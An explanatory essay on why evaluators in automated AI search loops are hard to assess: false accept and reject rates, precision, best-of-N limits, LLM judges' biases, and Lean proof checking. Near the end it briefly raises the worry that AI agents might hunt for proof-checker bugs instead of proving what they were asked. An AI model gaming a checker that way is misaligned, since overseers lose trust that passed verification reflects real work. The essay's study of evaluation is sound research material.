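# Why the quality of an evaluator is hard to measure when nothing scores the evaluator automatically

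## What an evaluator does in an automated search

In an automated search, a computer produces many versions of a piece of work, such as a program, a proof, an engineering design or a scientific paper. It scores each version and makes new ones from those that scored well. Evolutionary algorithms, the older form of automated search, make random changes and use the scores to find the rare improvement. In newer systems, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI model behind chatbots, writes changes intended to improve the work.

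Each version is a *candidate*. The *evaluator* determines whether a candidate is good enough, and it can be a test suite, another program, a language model or a person. The cycle of generating candidates, evaluating them and building on the ones kept is a *search loop*. The evaluator's output is the loop's only information about whether it is making progress.

### One round of the loop

*EvoMaestro* (2026), a paper on steering such searches, describes a cycle shared by LLM-driven program-evolution systems. The system picks one or more parents from a database of candidate programs. An LLM reads the parents and either edits a single parent or combines several into a new program. The system then evaluates the new program, stores it in the database with its score, and repeats the cycle, with no person involved at any step.

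*EvoX* (2026) writes the evaluator as a function E(x) → (s(x), a(x)), which takes a candidate x and returns a score s(x) and by-products a(x) such as logs or error traces. The search has a fixed budget of evaluations, so a wrong verdict can waste some of them on the offspring of a bad candidate. People usually write the evaluator themselves. For example, AlphaEvolve, a system that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) applies to open problems in mathematics, starts from a few simple programs and a "fitness function" that the user typically supplies.

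In practice, keeping a candidate means letting later rounds build on it, and systems differ in how much they discard. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites itself. The paper's pseudocode adds every child that can still edit code to an archive, along with its score, and later rounds draw their parents from that archive. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. An LLM looks over the end points of each stage of experiments and chooses only one as the root of the next stage, dropping the other branches.

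Two examples show how much the evaluator can vary while the loop stays the same. The first is a search over coding agents, which are LLMs with tools for reading, editing and running code. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) studies such searches. In the simplest version, an agent edits its own source code, the edited agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and a test suite counts how many of its solutions pass. If more solutions pass than with the old agent, the search continues from the edited one.

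A test suite is a *mechanical check*, an evaluator that follows a fixed procedure without using judgement. A proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal proof, is also a mechanical check. Mechanical checks can still be wrong about what people care about. For example, a program can pass every test and fail on an input that no test covers.

The second example is an agent that writes scientific papers. Iacob and colleagues point out that no script can check whether prose is well written, so they replace the tests with an *LLM judge*, a language model used as an evaluator. Their initial reviewer is an LLM with a short instruction to read the paper as if for a top machine-learning venue. For each candidate paper, it returns a summary, strengths, weaknesses and a one-word verdict, Accept or Reject. The search adds up the verdicts on many papers and makes further edits to the writing agents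 with the best record, counting their descendants' papers as well as their own.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the basic LLM judge as a function ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing judged, C is whatever else the judge receives (instructions, a rubric, perhaps a reference answer) and ŷ is the verdict. Some newer judges also run code or look up sources first, which gives them more evidence, but the verdict still rests on a model's judgement. LLM judges are attractive because human judgement, long the standard for open-ended work, is slow and expensive, and fixed scoring rules need a target that someone can write down exactly.

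### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Checking whether a verdict is right requires something to compare it with. A *reference label* is a verdict on a candidate that people treat as correct when they test an evaluator. Lu and colleagues used a conference's decisions to accept or reject papers as reference labels for their automated reviewer, and Iacob and colleagues used test results as reference labels for LLM judges that review code. *Meta-evaluation* measures how good an evaluator is, most directly by running it on candidates that have reference labels and counting the matches. Treating a label as correct can involve assumptions. For instance, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes human assessment as ground truth and assumes that the humans either agree or have a set procedure for resolving their disagreements.

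If both verdict and truth are yes-or-no, there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a search produces 100 candidates, 20 of them good, and the evaluator passes 90% of good candidates and 30% of bad ones. (These are the error rates in a worked example by Lee and colleagues; the 20 is an arbitrary choice.)

| | Candidate is good | Candidate is bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 18 (correct) | 24 (*false accepts*) | 42 |
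| Evaluator rejects | 2 (*false rejects*) | 56 (correct) | 58 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Three quantities describe this table completely:

- p, the *base rate*, is the share of generated candidates that are in fact good: 20/100 = 0.20.
- t is the share of good candidates that the evaluator passes: 18/20 = 0.90. The false reject rate is therefore 1 − t = 0.10.
- f is the share of bad candidates that the evaluator passes: 24/80 = 0.30.

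The base rate is a property of whatever generates the candidates, while t and f are properties of the evaluator. Lee and colleagues use the terms from medical statistics, where t is the sensitivity of a test and 1 − f is its specificity.

The evaluator accepts a share pt + (1 − p)f of the candidates, here 0.18 + 0.24 = 0.42. Anyone who sees only its output would think the search succeeds 42% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. More than half of the accepted candidates are bad. With these values of t and f, the acceptance rate overstates the base rate when p is below 0.75 and understates it when p is above 0.75. In the extreme case, an evaluator that accepts everything has a perfect t of 1 but is useless because f is also 1. Its acceptance rate is 100% whatever the candidates are like.

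Something close to that extreme occurs in practice. In one of their coding searches, Iacob and colleagues compared every verdict of their LLM code reviewers with the test result for the same patch (a set of edits to a program). One early reviewer had accepted 95.6% of the passing patches and all 26 failing ones. The last reviewer accepted 35.0% of the passing patches and 20.8% of the failing ones. It had a modest ability to tell them apart, but it rejected about two thirds of the patches that passed the tests.

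The table also helps to separate three questions: whether an accepted candidate is good, whether the evaluator was right to accept it, and how often the evaluator is right. The first is about the work, and the second is about a single verdict. An evaluator can get a single verdict right for no good reason, as the evaluator that accepts everything does with every good candidate. The third is about t and f over many candidates, and it is the only one that meta-evaluation tries to answer. Knowing these rates does not identify which 24 of the 42 accepted candidates are mistakes, and finding one mistake gives little evidence about the rates.

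### The same verdict twice, and the right verdict

An evaluator is *consistent* if it gives the same verdict when it is given the same candidate again, and *accurate* if its verdicts are right. Consistency is much easier to measure because running the evaluator twice requires no reference labels, which makes it a tempting substitute for accuracy.

A judge can be consistent without being accurate. If it always prefers the answer it reads first, it will give the same verdict every time a comparison is repeated, but the verdict will flip whenever the answers are swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found a milder version of this in a study of 21 LLM judges. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test-retest reliability of the 21, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect repetition. Yet its choices between first and second position were 19 percentage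 points away from an even split, with every pair shown in both orders. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with objectively correct labels, it matched the label 64.5% of the time, where guessing would give about half.

Averaging over repeated runs doesn't correct this kind of error. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs for the 11 LLM essay graders it tested. Lowering the temperature can therefore make a judge look more consistent, but changing it barely affected how harshly each judge graded. Each judge's scores were consistently wrong in its own direction, so averaging more runs only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong score.

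A judge must at least be consistent, because one that both accepts and rejects the same candidate is wrong one of those times. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore tests a judge's consistency first, without human labels, and compares the judge with humans only if it passes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that a verdict should stay the same after edits that don't affect quality and change after a small edit that does. Judges selected for doing well at the first scored 0.945 on staying the same and 0.319 on changing when they should. This is discouraging for a search, which consists largely of small edits, some of which affect quality.

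### Why no single number describes an evaluator

An evaluator's t and f depend partly on the candidates it judges. Norman and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, on three standard sets of answer pairs, and it agreed with the reference labels 84.1%, 66.4% and 89.2% of the time. Some of the spread probably reflects differences in what the labels represent, since one set records human preferences and another records objective correctness. But the rates can also vary within one task and one kind of label. Iacob and colleagues' last code reviewer accepted 35.0% of passing patches overall, but 47% of the passing patches among the 337 that an earlier reviewer had also judged. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accounts for this variation in its statistics by allowing a judge's error rates to differ across regions of the material.

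The acceptance threshold also matters. Many evaluators return a score, and someone has to choose the score at which a candidate passes. Lowering this threshold can let through more good candidates, which raises t, and more bad ones, which raises f, but it can't reduce either rate. It can also change which candidates look best. Iacob and colleagues compared proof-writing agents on Olympiad problems, with LLM graders giving each proof up to 7 points. When a pass required full marks, a hand-built agent led their best evolved one by 55.0% to 48.3%. When 6 points were enough, the evolved agent led by 61.7% to 55.0%. Both gaps are within the noise, with 60 gradings per agent, but the change in ranking came entirely from the threshold, since the graders and proofs were the same in both comparisons.

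An LLM judge that answers Accept or Reject still has a threshold, but it is implicit in the prompt and the model. Iacob and colleagues tested a review prompt taken from Lu and colleagues on 100 papers from a dataset in which half had been accepted. The prompt accepted 13% of the papers and agreed with the labels on 63%. If the 100 papers also split evenly, it accepted about a quarter of the good papers (t = 0.26) and none of the bad ones (f = 0). When Lu and colleagues tested their own reviewer, which combined five reviews and ran on a different model, it erred toward accepting, with t = 0.83 and f = 0.45 on papers from 2017 to 2024. The two tests differ in too many ways to say what caused the reversal, but it shows that a result for "the reviewer" applies to a particular combination of prompt, model and set of papers.

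Last, there is the relative cost of the two errors. Lu and colleagues compared their automated reviewer with human reviewers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of t and 1 − f, and got 0.69 for the automated reviewer and 0.66 for the humans, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Behind those similar figures are quite different evaluators. The human reviewers had t = 0.48 and f = 0.17, which makes them strict, and the automated reviewer was lenient. (The human figures come from an experiment at another conference, where two committees judged the same submissions, so the comparison is rough.)

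At these rates, if 35 of 100 papers were good, about the proportion in the automated reviewer's test, the automated reviewer would make 29 false accepts and 6 false rejects, and the humans would make 11 and 18. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the humans do better, with 29 errors against 35. If rejecting a good paper is twice as bad as accepting a bad one, the automated reviewer does better, with a weighted total of 41 against 47. Accuracy doesn't settle the comparison, because it also depends on the proportion of good papers. On the same set of papers, rejecting every paper matched the automated reviewer's accuracy of 65%.

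The people who run a search therefore need to know t and f for their evaluator on the candidates that the search actually produces. To estimate those rates, they need to know which candidates are good. Where no mechanical check can settle that, they have to rely on another judgement, which has error rates of its own.

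## How wrong verdicts waste a search's compute

A generated candidate is both good and accepted with probability tp, and both bad and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The share of accepted candidates that are good, usually called *precision*, is therefore

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose an evaluator passes 80% of good candidates and 5% of bad ones. If one candidate in twenty is good, precision is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0475), or about 46%, so more than half of the candidates the search keeps are bad. If one in a hundred is good, precision drops to 14%.

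| Base rate p | t | f | Share of accepted candidates that are good | Candidates generated per good one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 80% | 6.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 46% | 25 |
| 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 14% | 125 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 51% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 81% | 25 |

Acceptance by the evaluator multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by t/f, which is 16 here. Odds of 1 to 19 become 16 to 19, and odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99. When good candidates are rare, f affects precision much more than t does. At starting odds of 1 to 19, removing every false reject raises precision only from 46% to 51%, while cutting f from 0.05 to 0.01 raises it to 81%.

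The last column shows the effect of false rejects. On average, a search has to generate 1/(tp) candidates for each good one it keeps. With t = 0.8 and p = 0.05, that is 25 candidates, compared with 20 if the evaluator never rejected good work. The false accept rate doesn't affect this number.

### Why the same evaluator does worse late in a search

Base rates of a few percent do occur. Fortune (2026) reported on a two-day run in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent look for ways to train a small language model faster. It carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, just under 3%. If those 20 were the only good ones, an evaluator with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05 would have kept 16 of them, along with 34 of the other 680. (Karpathy's 20 changes together also sped up the training of a larger model by 11%, so some of them were certainly real, though this doesn't show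 that each one was.)

Other searches have much higher reported rates. *AgentGA* (2026), which describes a search over programs written by agents, reports that 53.0% of 2,156 new experiments beat the parent they started from. But that figure is based on the search's own scores, so it is closer to an acceptance rate than to p.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, came closer to measuring p directly. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions, and scored every rewrite on 600 test items that the search never used. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by the kind of answer they need, between 75% and 100% of the first rewrites improved on the one-sentence starting instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task. If the evaluator stays the same, with t at 0.8 and f at 0.05,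 a fall in p from 0.75 to 0.04 lowers precision from 98% to 40%.

In practice t and f probably get worse as well, because late improvements tend to be small. When Hu and Tang compare two instructions on n items, the random error in the difference is about √(v/n). Here v reflects how often the two instructions give different results on an item, and it was roughly 0.03 to 0.2 in their runs. At v = 0.1, the error is about 8 percentage points with 16 items and 2 points with 256, so a real gain of one or two points is too small to detect with 16 items. An evaluator that can't detect the difference at all has t = f, and the formula then gives a precision of p, the same as accepting at random.

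A search can also stall. In one run described in *Organon* (2026), 38 of 100 candidates improved on their parent and the best score more than doubled, but the last 23 attempts set no new record. The agent in charge attributed this to a rule that limited how much each edit could change. From within the search, it is hard to tell whether good candidates have run out or the evaluator can no longer identify them.

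### What changes when rounds build on each other

In a search loop, new candidates are built on accepted ones, so a false accept also wastes the compute spent on its descendants, and errors accumulate along a line of descent. If each accepted step has a 46% chance of being a real improvement, independently of the others, the chance that three in a row are all real is about 10%, compared with about 53% when the evaluator's precision is 81%.

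Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, looked for this accumulation in searches meant to improve an agent by editing the text it works from, such as prompts and written skills. They re-scored every intermediate version from sixteen search runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, scoring each version eight times per task where the search had scored it once. The agents had gained 6.9 to 9.0 points by the searches' own scores, but the change on re-scoring was between +0.4 and −3.2 points, because each round had kept whichever version got a lucky score.

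Zeng and colleagues found a similar result when they tested single decisions. In a fixed pool of 100 candidate skills, 30.5% were worse than the baseline, but these made up 62.1% of the candidates accepted based on one run. The interval around the second figure is plus or minus 43 points, so it doesn't show that selection was worse than chance. It is consistent with another result from the same pool, where choosing between two skills by their one-run scores identified the better one 49.7% of the time. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether any of this applies to searches over programs with deterministic scores, where other groups have reported gains that build up steadily.

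A false accept can also cause false rejects later. If a candidate wins a round partly by luck on a small test set, and the search keeps using that set, later candidates have to beat an inflated score. A slightly better candidate with ordinary luck will then fail. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. Their data are consistent with it, but they did not isolate it as a cause, and drawing a fresh test set every round didn't raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it. Their data do clearly show inflated scores. When their loops chose candidates using 16 items, the final score exceeded accuracy on unused items by 13 to 20 points, compared with 1 to 5 points when they used 256 items.

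A false reject can remove a line of work that might have produced a better result. The search in *AgentGA* runs three lines in parallel. In 8 of the 14 runs that lasted at least ten iterations, the line that finished best was not leading at the midpoint, so a search that kept only the leader could have lost it. One remedy is an archive like the one in *Darwin Godel Machine*. The search in *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) keeps even inferior candidates in its archive so later rounds can return to them. A false reject can then be reversed, but the archive also keeps the mistaken score, and the model that picks the next parents reads those scores.

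### Why more candidates cannot remove false accepts

When good candidates are rare but each candidate takes little compute to generate, a search can keep generating them until the evaluator accepts one. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why this often can't let weak language models match strong ones, although by 2024 many researchers had hoped it would. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that the evaluator accepts one, but doesn't change the probability that an accepted candidate is right. That probability is the evaluator's precision, and it limits the accuracy of the whole procedure however many candidates the search generates.

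They tested this on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, with the original unit tests as the evaluator and much more extensive tests providing the reference labels. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match it.

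When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even with free compute. Further attempts hurt because easy tasks are solved early, and the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly those with a very low p, where an acceptance is likely to be false. Stroebl and colleagues were much less concerned about false rejects, because one can always generate another candidate.

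*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) replicated part of this. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the stronger the model, the more often its wrong programs passed the tests, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These rates are values of f, so they don't contradict Stroebl and colleagues, whose ceiling is precision. A strong model can combine a high f with high precision because it writes few wrong programs. For example, with t = 1, a model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.31 has a precision of 97%, and one with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015 has 88%.

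Iyengar's main result, from October 2026, is an exact formula for *best-of-N*, in which a system generates N candidates and submits one. Let s = tp + f(1 − p), the acceptance rate. If the system submits a random accepted candidate, and nothing when it has none, then

P(the submission is good) = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the precision and the second is the chance that at least one candidate gets through. With t = 0.8 and p = 0.05, the formula gives:

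| Candidates generated (N) | f = 0.05 | f = 0.01 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| 20 | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| 50 | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| 100 | 46% | 80% | 98% |

For small N, the three columns are nearly the same. Iyengar proves that false accepts can lower the success rate by at most N × f, and concludes that a search with a small budget performs as if its evaluator were perfect. That conclusion holds only for false accepts. With a single candidate, the evaluator can reject a correct answer but can't replace a wrong one, so it lowers the success rate from 5% to 4%. Similarly, when an LLM checker filtered a single attempt at each of 492 GitHub issues, the share resolved fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

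The formula assumes that the candidates for a task are independent, and tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves an average problem from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. They actually solve 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Many systems also submit the highest-scoring candidate instead of a random accepted one, so their ceiling is the precision among the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the average.

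### When asking again helps

Asking the evaluator several times about each candidate and taking the majority verdict can lower f only if the evaluator's errors vary between calls. Suppose every bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing each time, every good one has an 80% chance, and the calls are independent. A majority of three then has f = 0.007 and t = 0.90, and at p = 0.05 precision rises from 46% to 87%. Now suppose instead that 5% of bad candidates fool the evaluator every time and the rest never do, and that it consistently rejects the same fifth of the good ones. The single-call rates are the same as before, but taking a majority of any number of calls does not change t, f or precision.

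Real cases lie in between, and majority voting can make things worse. If most calls accept a particular wrong answer, voting turns a likely false accept into a near-certain one. Iyengar shows that, with many candidates, voting raises the precision ceiling exactly when it lowers the ratio f/t. Voting can therefore help even when f goes up, provided t goes up by a larger factor.

Iyengar tested this with eight LLM judges, sending each call to one of them at random. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, using nine calls instead of one led to the acceptance of 5% more wrong answers and 3% more right ones, and the success rate barely changed. At least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of right answers by 7%. With 64 candidates per question,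 the success rate rose by 4.8 percentage points. Nine calls to a single judge would probably help less, since its mistakes are likely to be more alike than those of eight different models.

### Acting on wrong complaints

Some loops use a judge to guide revisions as well as to decide whether to keep or discard a candidate. The judge lists what is wrong, a model edits the candidate to fix those problems, and the cycle repeats. If a complaint is wrong, the model may damage the candidate by "fixing" something that was fine.

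In October 2026, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak measured this in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* using IFEval, a benchmark of instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. They collected 1,080 responses, which together had 1,664 requirements to meet and already met 84% of them. In one arm, an LLM judge saw only the response, without the instruction, and the model that had written the response revised it using the judge's report. In a control arm, the model was told to revise without a report.

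After one round, the share of requirements met had fallen to 70% with the judge's reports and risen to 87% without them. The reports did not help the model find its mistakes, since it fixed 90 requirements with them and 98 without. The difference came from the requirements it broke, 331 with the reports and 56 without. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331, and the model broke the other 146 through edits meant to fix something else. In a three-round version on 300 responses, the share fell every round, from 85% to 73%, 71% and 68%.

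Few people would deliberately build a judge that can't see the instruction, so Kumar and colleagues also tried one that saw the user's request without the checkable requirements, as if those were in a separate system prompt. It still did harm, breaking 66 requirements and fixing 28 across the 300 responses. A judge from a different model family also did harm. When the judge saw the full instruction, the work improved slightly, to about 88%, but this was hardly better than revising with no report.

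However, leaving the judge out is not always safer. On GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, the bare instruction to revise did the most damage, lowering accuracy by 19 points and spoiling 69 of 265 correct solutions. Reports from the judge that couldn't see the problem lowered accuracy by about 4 points, which is within noise. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model can check a word limit by rereading the instruction but has nothing to check finished arithmetic against, so pressure to revise makes it abandon right answers. Without the answer key, the best policy on GSM8K was to leave the solutions alone or use a better judge. The second judge family raised accuracy by about 6 points when it could see the full problem.

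They explain the overall pattern by the precision of the complaints, meaning the share that point to a real defect. This is plausible, and the formula at the start of this section shows how easily precision can be low. When 84% of requirements are already met, a judge that catches every real failure but also flags half of the satisfied requirements will be wrong in about three quarters of its complaints. But the direct evidence is thin, because each comparison that ranked the judges by precision had only three arms, and one of those was a perfect report taken from the checker.

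### Does the noise average out?

Training can still succeed when some verdicts are wrong. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a language model to write code and corrupted some of the verdicts it learned from. With up to 20% corrupted, average performance stayed within one percentage point of training on clean verdicts, though the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. In its model of training, noise mainly slows learning as long as t − f is above zero, and reverses the outcome only when t − f is negative.

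By that standard, an evaluator with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05 is excellent, because t − f = 0.75. Yet at p = 0.01, 86% of what it accepts is bad. The high t − f matters more in training, which adds up many verdicts, none of them decisive, so a consistent tendency to favour good work shows through the noise. The 86% matters more in a search that keeps one candidate and discards the others, because the result depends much more on each verdict.

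Comparing two systems over many items resembles training in this respect. The evaluator passes a share f + (t − f)p of a system's outputs. If t and f are the same for both systems, the gap between their pass rates is t − f times the true gap. The measured gap is too small but has the right sign, and enough items will reveal it. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a finding that, in ranking texts, judges disagree mostly about pairs that are close in quality, which limits the effect of their disagreement on the rankings.

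The argument fails when the evaluator's errors favour one of the systems. Suppose system A gets 50% of its answers right and system B gets 60%, and the judge passes 80% of right answers from either. It passes 5% of B's wrong answers but 30% of A's, perhaps because A's answers are longer. A's pass rate is then 55% and B's is 50%. Testing on more items only makes the wrong ranking look more certain. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong bias toward longer answers in cheap models and none in the most capable ones, so each judge needs a separate check.

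Adding judges helps only with errors that they don't share. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the standard formula for the variance of the average bias of k judges, σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k], where σ² is the variance of each judge's bias and ρ is the correlation between judges' biases. This variance never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.9, twelve judges reduce bias only about as well as 1.1 independent ones would. Averaging still shrinks their random noise to 29% of a single judge's, so the panel looks far more precise than it is.

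Even purely random error does harm when a search picks a single winner, because the candidate with the top score tends to be one that the evaluator overrated. Economists call this the winner's curse. Arbuzov gives its expected size as √(V(1 − λ)) × m, where V is the variance of the scoring error, λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality, and m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose error and quality vary equally, so that λ = 0.5. The best-scoring of 100 candidates then appears to be 3.5 standard deviations of quality above average, but is really about 1.8 above. It is still a good pick, but half of its apparent lead is error, and a search that treats its score as accurate will set too high a standard for later candidates.

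The same judge can therefore be adequate for one purpose and poor for the other. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a GPT-5 judge scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing the judge's favourite answer to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choice would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and the judge gave equal scores to two thirds of the pairs. Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation can be suitable for comparing models across many prompts.

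### More candidates or a better evaluator?

In the best-of-N table, whether adding candidates or lowering f helps more depends on how many candidates the search already has. With 5 candidates and f = 0.05, the success rate is 17%. Doubling the number of candidates raises it to 27%, while cutting f to 0.01 raises it to only 18%. With 50 candidates, doubling the number adds half a percentage point, while cutting f to 0.01 adds 29 percentage points.

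It is just as easy to work on the wrong kind of error. For each good candidate it keeps, a search generates (1 − t)/(tp) extra candidates to make up for false rejects, and it also keeps f(1 − p)/(tp) bad ones. Suppose it then spends d candidates' worth of compute following up each one it has kept. False accepts waste more than false rejects when d is greater than (1 − t)/(f(1 − p)). With t = 0.8, f = 0.05 and p = 0.05, the threshold is about 4. With the rates that Lu and colleagues found for their lenient paper reviewer, it is about 0.6, and with those of the stricter human reviewers, 4.7. (This leaves out the value of any line of work that a false reject ends for good.)

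None of these quantities can be read from the search's own records, because very different evaluators can have the same acceptance rate. When p = 0.05, the evaluator with t = 0.8 and f = 0.05 accepts 8.75% of candidates. An evaluator with t = 1 and f ≈ 0.04 accepts the same share with a precision of 57%, and one with t = 0.2 and f ≈ 0.08 does so with a precision of 11%.

Experiments with whole searches don't supply a general rule either. Hu and Tang found that raising the number of test items from 16 to 256 increased the real gain of one model's loop on TREC from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but required sixteen times as much evaluation. The same increase made no detectable difference on arithmetic problems. It also didn't detectably help GEPA, a widely used prompt optimiser with a fixed budget, because GEPA could try about ten times as many candidates with the smaller test set. Stricter acceptance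 rules, which ought to lower f, did no better over whole runs than keeping any rewrite that scored higher. One of them, a conventional significance test, lost 7 to 12 points of real gain on TREC because it rejected too many good rewrites.

Iyengar compared several rules of thumb, such as always using the strongest model or always checking each answer nine times, and each lost at least 2.5 points in some setting. Generating as many candidates as possible and checking each one once was nearly optimal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA. A method that first estimated p, t and f from a small pilot stayed within about 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. The pilot used candidates already labelled right or wrong, mostly by answer keys and thorough test suites, neither of which exists in a search for good papers or research ideas.

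## Why measuring one evaluator seems to require another

Where there is no answer key, the obvious source of labels is another evaluator, which then needs measuring itself. The argument that this never ends has five steps:

1. To measure an evaluator's errors, one must know which of its verdicts are wrong.
2. Knowing that takes a second source of verdicts.
3. If the second source is automatic, it is itself an evaluator with unknown errors.
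4. If it were known to be better and were cheap, the search would use it directly.
5. So the chain has to end in something that people accept on other grounds.

Steps 1, 2 and 5 are meant as logical claims. Steps 3 and 4 are practical claims about which automatic checks exist and what resources they require, so they can be true of research papers but false of proofs.

### What a measurement has to start from

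Step 1 is slightly too strong, because we can work out an evaluator's error rates without judging any single verdict. Suppose an evaluator accepts 65% of a pool in which 80% of the candidates are good, and 35% of a pool in which 20% are good. If it accepts good candidates at rate t and bad ones at rate f, its acceptance rate in a pool with a share p of good candidates is f + (t − f)p. The 30-point gap between the pools must then equal 0.6 × (t − f), so t − f = 0.5, which gives f = 0.25 and t = 0.75. But someone had to know the share of good candidates in each pool, and the calculation assumes that t and f are the same in both.

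An evaluator's contradictions also put a lower limit on its error rate, without any second source. If two runs over the same candidates disagree about 10% of them, one verdict in each contradictory pair is wrong, so at least 5% of all the verdicts are wrong. The true error rate can be much higher. An evaluator that accepts everything never contradicts itself, so its lower limit is zero even if many of its verdicts are wrong.

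Anything beyond that requires information from outside the evaluator. That information could be a second set of verdicts, but knowing how the candidates were made can also be enough. With that change, the first two steps hold.

### Where a proof checker ends the chain

Iacob and colleagues accept a version of step 3. They write that training an evaluator on known answers "just moves the problem one level higher", because the agents eventually outgrow that evaluator too. This is much less of a problem in formal mathematics.

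Lean is a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail that a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, this checking is done by the *kernel*, which *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes as a small trusted component that must check every proof. The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a reader who trusts the kernel can ignore how the proof was produced.

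This made a large difference in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. He had made the proof with the AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that it came as about 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No journal referee could have read that much, yet people certified the proof as correct the next day.

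The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, which several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts review.) Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without an error and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independent checker called nanoda checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

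A search for a Lean proof of a fixed statement therefore has an evaluator with f very close to zero, but not exactly zero, because the kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the famous Collatz conjecture. Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda both accepted it, although it was invalid. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces this to two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Developers had already fixed the bug in nanoda, and they had a fix for the kernel an hour after the report.

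The episode bears on whether a second checker is worth having. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), the computer scientist Lawrence Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more bugs in Lean's kernel and that nanoda caught all of them. But those bugs came from a deliberate search, so it remains unclear whether a second checker has ever kept anyone from believing a false theorem.

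Another worry was that AI agents would look for such bugs instead of proving what they were asked to. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone told it to.

Lean's developers responded by evaluating the checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, offers 140 downloadable tests that a checker should accept and 97 that it should reject. This is ordinary meta-evaluation with reference labels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a further step, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own consistency. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't contain a contradiction. But the official Lean kernel checked that proof, and the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so there is now a version in a second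 language.

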